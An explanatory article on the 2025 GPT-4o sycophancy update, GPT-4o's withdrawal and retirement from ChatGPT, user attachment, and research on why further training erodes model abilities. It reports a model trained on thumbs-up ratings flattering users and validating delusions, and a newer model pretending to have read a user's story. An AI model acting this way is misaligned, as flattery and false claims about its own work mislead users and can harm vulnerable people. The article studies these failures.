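Companies that build on OpenAI's models can pin a snapshot until OpenAI shuts it down, but people who use the ChatGPT app can't, because OpenAI decides which version each name in the app's menu refers to. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, made the chatbot flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought the old model back for paying customers after protests. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in 2026.

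The flattery was an accident, but OpenAI had meant to remove some of the behavior that GPT-4o's admirers missed after August. People disagree about whether that behavior should have stayed.

### How OpenAI made the April update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model in ChatGPT. Each update involves new post-training, which rates the model's answers using several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behavior. Engineers often test many small changes to this process separately before combining them in one model.

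The April update changed how OpenAI used customer feedback, altered ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and used more recent training data, among other things. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

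An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the feedback signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer earns more reward when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

which is true when *w* is above one third. Two changes that each raise the weight of feedback from 0 to 0.2 would be harmless alone, but together they would raise it to 0.4 and teach the model to flatter. OpenAI has not published its weights. It said only that each change had looked beneficial individually and may have contributed.

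### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on subjects such as math, coding and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, but those that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In A/B tests, it gave the new version to a small number of customers and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls a "vibe check".

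The offline evaluations looked good partly because none of the ones used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn, so good results were not independent evidence of quality. The tests were also too short to show whether people would still like the flattery after a month. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

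Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Customers in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH, and the ChatGPT team watched the daily return rate closely. The staff responsible for the chatbot's tone said HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people with over-the-top language.

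The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers found the behavior "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI put the customer data ahead of its testers' judgment and later called the launch "the wrong call". It could have measured the problem, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

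### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. In its release note, quoted by BGR, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds. Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery without changing the model's weights. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

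That version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Because a rollback restores an entire old version, this one also restored GG's faults. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

### What OpenAI promised afterwards

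OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise about announcements is the easiest to check, and its *Model Release Notes* suggest that the company has only partly kept it. In June 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it was withdrawing a days-old snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, after automated monitoring found more flagged content. The next day it warned that a voice update might slightly reduce audio quality. Between January and May 2026 it announced five changes to the style of its everyday models. The notes on these changes described improvements and listed no known limitations,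 though one announced the removal of an editing tool.

OpenAI disclosed another change late. On January 10, 2026, it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two settings. It also accidentally reduced a third, "Extended", so customers who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for 25 days. The release notes record these changes only under February 4, when OpenAI corrected the mistake.

Outsiders know less about the internal promises. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI created new evaluations for that launch, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, so it tests more of its models' behavior than it did in April 2025. The release notes mention no launch that OpenAI blocked because of a model's personality.

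### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. One aim was to spare people a confusing menu of models, since GPT-5 could automatically detect when a question needed more reasoning.

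GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Within a day of GPT-5's launch, Altman said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying customers had it back. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work was "a mistake".

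Users who chose GPT-4o could still get answers from another model. In September, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because it also counts free users, who could not. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users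 would be 2% of paying customers.

Fifteen days was short notice for GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, though business and education customers could keep using the model inside custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. When OpenAI announced further removals from ChatGPT that May, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

Some people tried to recreate GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which still offered it, but the newest dated snapshot there was from November 2024. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to release that month's ChatGPT version as a dated model, but Wu found that it never did. The alias for the ChatGPT version disappeared on February 17, 2026, so even users who could pin a model could not keep the version they knew.

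### What users said they had lost

Protesters on X used the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and labeled every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person called it a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was "a huge blow". Another had named the chatbot and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

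Lai also found that posts about losing a choice used the language of rights more often than other posts (27.7% against 14.9%). This fits the idea that people were angry about being forced to switch as well as about what they had lost, though word counts cannot show cause.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from August 8 and 9, mostly on X, and found attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts and 29 of 76 English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but it could also reflect who uses X in each country. Both figures may be somewhat high because Naito assigned ambiguous posts to the more emotional category.

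Wu's study is much larger and also covers the final removal, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count toward two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for continued access, and only about 1% for compensation or a similar remedy. These figures are provisional because only one person has checked how the model sorted reasons, using 200 posts, and nobody has yet checked how it sorted demands in the same way.

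People who post under #keep4o already want the model kept, and a few of them post a lot. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. The studies describe what committed users valued but cannot show how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same.

Some complaints were about ability. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction and said that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it hadn't.

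### Did the newer models have less empathy?

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, such as one with a lonely retiree, and ran each conversation five times on each of three models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
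|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores barely differed, but the newer models were better at noticing danger and somewhat more willing to give advice the judge considered risky. Keeman and Keeman considered the gap in noticing danger most serious in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognizing a crisis averaged 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

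The empathy result does not show that users were mistaken. The system prompt told every model to "be warm", so the test measured whether the models could be warm when asked, while users were complaining about GPT-5's default behavior. All the empathy scores were high, and the judge may not detect what makes a reply feel personal. The judge came from the first author's company, and no one had validated it against human experts. Most complaints were also not about GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation. The finding on crises is more useful, because the differences are larger and psychiatrists who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 reached a similar conclusion.

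### The case that GPT-4o did harm

Days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company made GPT-5 less validating and more willing to challenge delusional beliefs. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford whose team compared the two models, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

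The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. They also do not separate the effects of GPT-4o's ordinary warmth, the extra flattery of the spring updates, and safeguards that OpenAI admitted could weaken in long conversations. In a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have contributed, but people who were already lonely or unwell may also have used it more.

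Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills. She also warned that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

Both sides can be right, because a chatbot can be warm without flattering. It can comfort someone who has lost a job and still tell them that their business plan is weak. OpenAI seems to have agreed, since it later let customers choose a "friendly" style for models it considered safer. But kindness and flattery are hard to tell apart using thumbs-up ratings, so training on those ratings may increase both, and correcting the flattery may remove some of the kindness.

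OpenAI also had a commercial interest in how it balanced safety and friendliness. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that the serious mental health problems were under control and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again.

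### What OpenAI owed the people who relied on GPT-4o

A provider can be right to remove behavior that people enjoy and even depend on. The people who tested OpenAI's April update preferred it, so a rule that providers must preserve every behavior users like would have required OpenAI to keep it. That would have been a bad outcome. When an answer is praise, people's approval is weak evidence that it is good for them, and someone whose chatbot confirms a delusion is unlikely to report a fault.

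This defense justifies making a model less flattering and more alert to distress, but it doesn't justify everything OpenAI removed in August, such as the model a novelist preferred for critiques. When OpenAI announced the final retirement in January 2026, its stated reasons were low use, better replacements and a wish to concentrate on the models most people used, not safety.

Even a justified removal can hurt people if it comes without warning. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quotes, said that ChatGPT should be more careful with advice on personal decisions, but that losing this advice overnight could be painful for someone who already relied on it.

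How much notice a provider owes depends on how dangerous the behavior is and how long people have relied on it. OpenAI was right to withdraw the flattering version at once in April, because it was only days old and potentially harmful. By August, GPT-4o had been the default for well over a year. OpenAI went on offering it to paying customers for six more months, so it can't have believed the model had to disappear on August 7, and it had no good reason not to give notice.

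The case for a permanent choice is weaker because that choice would leave the most attached users with a model that seems to miss more crises. Naito also warns that attachment makes later safety changes harder to make. Naito recommends gradual rollouts and short periods when both models are available. Lai suggests archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to another model. Neither has tested whether these measures reduce distress.

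The switching that Turley confirmed in September was a compromise of sorts that let paying customers keep GPT-4o for most conversations and sent sensitive ones to a model OpenAI considered safer. But it overrode the choice people thought they had won back, and about a fifth of the posts with demands in Wu's sample objected to interventions like this. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell people which model was active if they asked, which helps only those who already suspect a switch.

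## Experiments on why training removes abilities

OpenAI disclosed more than companies usually do about the effects of training when it explained how a change to GPT-4o's rewards had helped make the model flatter users. Researchers have learned most about why training removes abilities by training open-weight models themselves. This lets them test a model before and after training, and change one part of the training at a time.

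Most of these experiments study catastrophic forgetting, where further training overwrites something the model could do. How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training method, and some abilities that seem lost are still there. A model trained from scratch may lack an ability that an earlier model had, but for a different reason, such as that its training data included too little text in a language.

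### How learning new data can damage an old ability

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training data. At each step, software calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Suppose a model has learned some old data and now trains on new data. Let *a* be the gradient of the loss on the old data, *b* the gradient of the loss on the new data, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The step changes the weights by Δ = −η*b*, and the old loss changes by approximately

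*a* · Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ = −η(*a* · *b*) + ½η² *b*ᵀ*Hb*.

The first term depends on whether the old and new data move the weights in the same direction. If they do, *a* · *b* is positive and the old loss falls too, as training on Danish might help a model with Icelandic. If they move the weights in opposite directions, the old loss rises. The second term depends on *H*, the curvature of the old loss, or how quickly its gradient changes. In a model that has learned the old data well, *a* is close to zero, so early damage comes mostly from curvature, which means it starts small and accelerates.

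Suppose a toy model has one weight, *w*, with an old loss of (*w* − 1)² and a new loss of (*w* − 2)². It starts at *w* = 1, where it fits the old data perfectly. Moving to 1.1 raises the old loss by only 0.01, but the last step of the same size, from 1.9 to 2, raises it by 0.19.

Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old data into the new, which researchers call replay. If a share *r* of the training data is old, training minimizes

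*r*(*w* − 1)² + (1 − *r*)(*w* − 2)².

The slope of this function is zero when 2*r*(*w* − 1) + 2(1 − *r*)(*w* − 2) = 0, so training ends at *w* = 2 − *r*. The old loss is then (1 − *r*)² and the new loss is *r*².

| Share of old data | Final weight | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here, a little replay lowers the old loss much more than it raises the new loss. The first 10% lowers the old loss by 0.19 and raises the new loss by 0.01. Going from 40% to 50% lowers the old loss by only 0.11 and raises the new loss by 0.09. No amount of replay brings both losses to zero, because one weight cannot equal both 1 and 2.

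Large models can do better because they have spare capacity. If the model has a second weight, *v*, that the old data does not use, and the new loss is (*w* + *v* − 2)², both losses are zero at *w* = 1 and *v* = 1. Training with any amount of replay eventually reaches that point. Without replay, training starts from *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, moves both weights equally and stops at 1.5 and 0.5. The old loss is then 0.25, compared with 1 in the model with one weight. With 99 spare weights, it would be 0.0001.

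Real models have billions of weights, so many settings of those weights fit the new data, and some leave old abilities almost unchanged. But nothing in ordinary training selects for those settings, and different abilities share many of the same weights, so fitting the new data can damage old abilities.

### What fine-tuning changes besides knowledge

Researchers used to measure forgetting mostly by testing what a model knew. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) also measured how models behave by default and how reliably they carry out instructions. They took seven finished models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with 80 billion weights, and trained them further for legal or medical work.

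The researchers compared two training methods. Fine-tuning used 60,000 example responses, half of them from the legal or medical field. Preference optimization used 126,000 comparisons between two answers and made the better answer more likely. They then ran about 19,300 questions from 28 benchmarks three times on each model. They reported changes relative to the original model, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%.

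| After fine-tuning on legal data | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information covered in a reply | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length and detail of replies | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Some of these changes may be welcome, since a lawyer might prefer a short answer without bullet points. Leaving out relevant information is harder to defend. The models also became more likely to refuse when a request lacked details. Gemma's willingness to attempt such requests fell by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%.

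Performance in other languages fell sharply in two of the model families, by as much as 29.4% for Llama. After its legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed this drop.

The legal material does not seem to have been the main cause of the losses. When Thede and colleagues trained models on a general dataset of the same size instead, some abilities declined less and others more. The training method had a more consistent effect. Under matched conditions, average performance fell by 2.7% after preference optimization and by 12.7% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Llama models covered 14.1% less information than the originals, but after subsequent preference optimization they covered 4.8%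 more than the originals. The second round may have retaught this skill, but the recovery would be easier to explain if fine-tuning had not removed it.

Larger models did not consistently forget less in this study, although the toy case suggests they should. The reason may be that size matters relative to the amount of new data, as Liu and Niehues (2025) suggest in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*. They fine-tuned five models with between 0.2 and 8 billion weights to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested them on languages and language combinations left out of the training.

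Most models forgot little when trained on about 117,000 pairs of sentences. With 54 million, forgetting was severe, and the small models built only for translation sometimes produced almost nothing usable. To check that the amount of data was responsible, the researchers trained on samples of different sizes from the larger collection. They saw little change at 12,000 sentences per language pair, some forgetting at 120,000 and severe forgetting at 1.2 million. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion. Thede and colleagues used far less data, which may be why model size made no clear difference in their results.

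One model in the translation study, Llama 3 8B, forgot a great deal even when trained on the small collection. The training improved its translations between English and five other languages, including Icelandic. But when asked to translate directly between two of those five, such as German and Icelandic, it wrote in the correct language only 22.1% of the time, down from 85.1% before. Every German sentence in its training data came with an English translation, so the researchers think it had learned to respond to German in English. An update could harm an Icelandic user in the same way even if its training data included plenty of Icelandic.

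A stable average can also hide forgetting within a single test. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 256 medical exam questions and then repeated four unrelated tests. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, because 3.61% of answers went from wrong to right while 3.56% went from right to wrong.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

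In fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Two groups of researchers compared the methods in 2025, and both found that reinforcement learning damages other abilities far less.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. For fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a larger Llama model. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not been trained on, and on mathematics and safety.

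| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning: trained task / other tasks | Reinforcement learning: trained task / other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
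| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

All figures in the table are changes in percentage points. Fine-tuning harmed conversation even more than the table suggests. In a test where a judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4, the original Llama model won 41.6% of the time. Its win rate fell to zero after fine-tuning on arithmetic, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task.

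Comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning could be unfair if one method used more aggressive training settings. When fine-tuning used a lower learning rate, the model forgot less but also learned less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' old abilities.

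Both groups attribute this mainly to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself writes during training. An invented example shows why training on such data preserves more of the model's existing behavior. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in Icelandic 30% of the time, correctly in English 10% of the time and wrongly 60% of the time. If the reward depends only on correctness, reinforcement learning can eliminate the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in the same proportion, 75% Icelandic and 25% English. Fine-tuning on English example answers pushes the model toward 100% English, although nobody wanted it to stop using Icelandic.

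Researchers measure how far a model's answers have moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* over possible answers *y*, it is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln[*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)].

In the example, where *P* is the new probabilities and *Q* the old ones, reinforcement learning ends ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 from the original model, and fine-tuning ends ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 away. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution closest to the original model. Fine-tuning can end at any solution the examples contain.

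The experiments support this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. A version that ignored wrong answers forgot roughly as little as the standard version, and a method that learned from other models' wrong answers forgot roughly as much as fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues removed the penalty that developers often add to reinforcement learning to keep a model near its starting point. This made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

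This result is surprising because one might expect reinforcement learning to abandon old behavior sooner than fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that both methods reduce a KL divergence between the model and a target. Fine-tuning estimates the divergence from the target's answers, while reinforcement learning estimates it from the model's own. Reducing reinforcement learning's version tends to concentrate the model on a few likely answers.

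In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning caused forgetting when they represented the whole model as a single bell curve. When they used two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning stretched the second curve and then drew probability away from the first to cover the new task. The second curve plays much the same role as the spare weight in the toy case. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did.

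### Does distance predict forgetting?

The two groups disagree about how well the KL divergence predicts the amount of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues call the link an "empirical forgetting law". They compared how far a model's answers on the new task had shifted with how much its performance on old tasks had dropped. In a small image-recognition model, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the model's internal activity accounted for 52% to 55%. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

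Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, which accounts for 27% of the variation. Some individual results go against the proposed law. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on general knowledge, training on its own earlier answers moved it by 3.0 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 14.0 points. Training on a larger model's answers moved it by 9.2 but lowered those scores by only 11.9 points.

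The figures are not directly comparable. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen, Razin and colleagues looked for a straight-line relationship across very different tasks and estimated each divergence from 100 examples. In a small Llama model, their arithmetic task produced divergences about twenty times as large as their knowledge task did, but somewhat less forgetting. Even if divergence is not a common scale for all tasks, it may still help a developer choose between two ways of teaching the same task.

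The proof also doesn't establish the law. It uses the divergence with the new probabilities as *P*, whereas the best predictor in the experiments had the old probabilities as *P*. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge not knowing why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities.

The two groups agree on the practical point that reinforcement learning changed models much less than fine-tuning did and caused much less forgetting. However, they rewarded models for correct answers to questions that a program could check. The GPT-4o update shows that a reward based on users' approval can teach a model an unwanted disposition even if the model keeps its knowledge.

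### Lost abilities and unreachable ones

A model that seems to have lost an ability may still have it, even if the usual prompts no longer elicit it. Even a hundred failed prompts can't prove that the ability is gone, because a single success with another prompt would prove that the model still has it.

Most reasoning models write out their working in English even when the question is in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia to reason in Greek so that Greek speakers could check the working. This training made their first version of Alibaba's Qwen model ignore instructions to reason in English. It followed that instruction on none of 1,000 Greek questions, whereas the original model had followed it every time.

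After the training, the model could still reason in English, and it did so 99.3% of the time when the questions were in English. It had lost the ability to choose English on request.

The researchers tried to repair this by training again on matched Greek and English versions of the same problems. After this, the new Qwen model obeyed the instruction on 44.8% of Greek questions, and a round of reinforcement learning raised that to 53.9%. Nvidia's two models did not obey it at all after the same matched training. OpenAI's open-weight model had obeyed 95% of the time even after Greek-only training, so the effect of identical examples depends on the model. A deployer that needs the old behavior might still be unable to restore it, even though the underlying ability is intact.

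Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found that several apparent losses came from their testing method. All twelve of their fine-tuned models scored lower than the original on common-sense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When asked for only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. Chance was a larger problem. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed that determines the starting values and the order of the examples, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Anyone who had trained only the second model could have reported a serious loss that the training data did not cause.

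One loss in the study may be real. After fine-tuning, the average score of OpenAI's model on nine general tests in Greek fell from 61.2 to 53.9. Adding 2% more examples that taught the model to finish its answers properly raised the average to 58.0. The researchers attribute the decline to answer format. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because these tests compare the probabilities of given answers and don't require the model to write one. The remaining loss was largest on tests of knowledge.

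O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for traces of forgotten facts inside a language model. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twenty facts, one after another. The facts were invented, so the model could not have learned them elsewhere. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

When the researchers taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model correctly answered just 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts at the end of training. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. In a further experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points, but using them for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference.

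The researchers then examined 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs where the model failed every question about a fact. They compared the probability it assigned to a sentence stating that fact before learning it, just after, and at the end of the run. The median case kept 69% of the original increase in log probability. If learning had made the sentence a million times more likely, it would still be about 14,000 times more likely than at the start. In 69% of its wrong answers to these questions, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. Repetition seems to have taught it to answer almost anything with a recent fact.

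This is weaker evidence of survival than the Greek result. O'Neill and colleagues report that they did not find a way to make the model answer correctly, and a sentence may remain more likely because the model kept some of its wording. Teaching the model twenty facts with varied examples also lowered its score on a small set of unrelated questions from 81.0% to 62.3%. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied ones did, so the size of the changes may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

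### Remedies and what they cost

Replay, which mixes examples from old tasks into the new training data, has the strongest support. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognize the stance a Chinese text takes on a topic, then tested it on four old tasks that they had kept out of the replay data. Without replay, accuracy on those four tasks fell by an average of 4.34 points. Replaying examples from one other old task barely helped, but with examples from four others, average accuracy rose by 0.86 points and the model learned the new task just as well.

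Replay normally requires old training data, which a deployer adapting someone else's model does not have. Cho and colleagues had the original model write its own practice questions and answers, which worked about as well as stored ones (+1.07 points). However, this method can preserve only what the original model writes well in a language, and only if someone thinks to include that language.

Replay limits learning of the new task more when it replaces new examples. In a smaller experiment with medical questions, the researchers replaced 59 of 256 new examples with self-generated replay. The worst loss on any old task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain in medicine also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49 points. They ran each version only twice, so these figures are rough.

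| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from four old tasks (Cho and colleagues) | Change on other tasks −4.34 → +0.86 points | Extra examples to keep and train on |
| Self-written replay (Cho and colleagues) | Change on other tasks −4.34 → +1.07 points | Time to generate the examples |
| Fresh self-written answers each round (Chen, Razin and colleagues) | Little or no forgetting, with gains similar to ordinary fine-tuning | Repeated generation and checking |
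| Instructions in the target language (Liu and Niehues) | Correct language 22.1% → 82.0% | Translating the instructions |
| Lower learning rate (Cho and colleagues) | Old correct answers kept 32.9% → 97.0% | Several trial runs; too low a rate may teach too little |
| Model merging (Thede and colleagues) | Less forgetting | Smaller gains in legal work |

Some remedies change the training examples. In the translation study, Liu and Niehues stopped Llama 3 8B from translating into the wrong language by writing each training instruction in the language they wanted the output in. Translation between English and the trained languages did not get worse. Chen, Razin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning but had the model write new example answers before each round of training, which gave much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. When the model wrote the answers only once, at the start, it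 still had severe forgetting.

On-policy data was less effective than direct training for teaching a model invented facts. In the experiment with invented facts, O'Neill and colleagues also trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the fact. The model later remembered 27% to 31% of the facts when it learned from its own answers, 13% when it learned from the copy's answers, and 46% when it was trained directly on varied examples. A model cannot easily discover an invented fact by writing its own answers, so someone has to supply it.

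The learning rate can matter more than anything else. Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model on the Chinese task at five learning rates. At the lowest, the model gained 12.0 points on that task and kept 97.0% of its previously correct answers on other tasks. At a rate a hundred times higher, it kept 32.9% and did 2.1 points worse on the Chinese task. The results in between did not follow a smooth pattern and came from only two runs each, so a developer would have to test several rates.

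Another group of remedies limits how much training can change the model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. Removing an adapter restores the old model exactly, but an active adapter can interfere with any ability. In the translation experiments, models trained with LoRA, the most common type of adapter, forgot no less than fully fine-tuned models. In CapTrack, models with smaller LoRA adapters forgot less but also learned less about law. O'Neill and colleagues tried to keep successive adapters from overlapping. Accuracy on earlier facts went from 44.4% to 46.7%, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

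Adapters have done better when combined with replay. In *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models*, K, Somani and colleagues (2026) taught a small text-classification model several languages in turn, adding an adapter for each language and one shared adapter. For replay, they regularly trained the shared adapter on English sentences with some words translated into a language taught earlier. Average accuracy at recognizing what a user wanted was 84.5% without replay and 90.4% with it, close to the 92.2% from training on all the languages together. The shared adapter increased the number of weights by about 2%.

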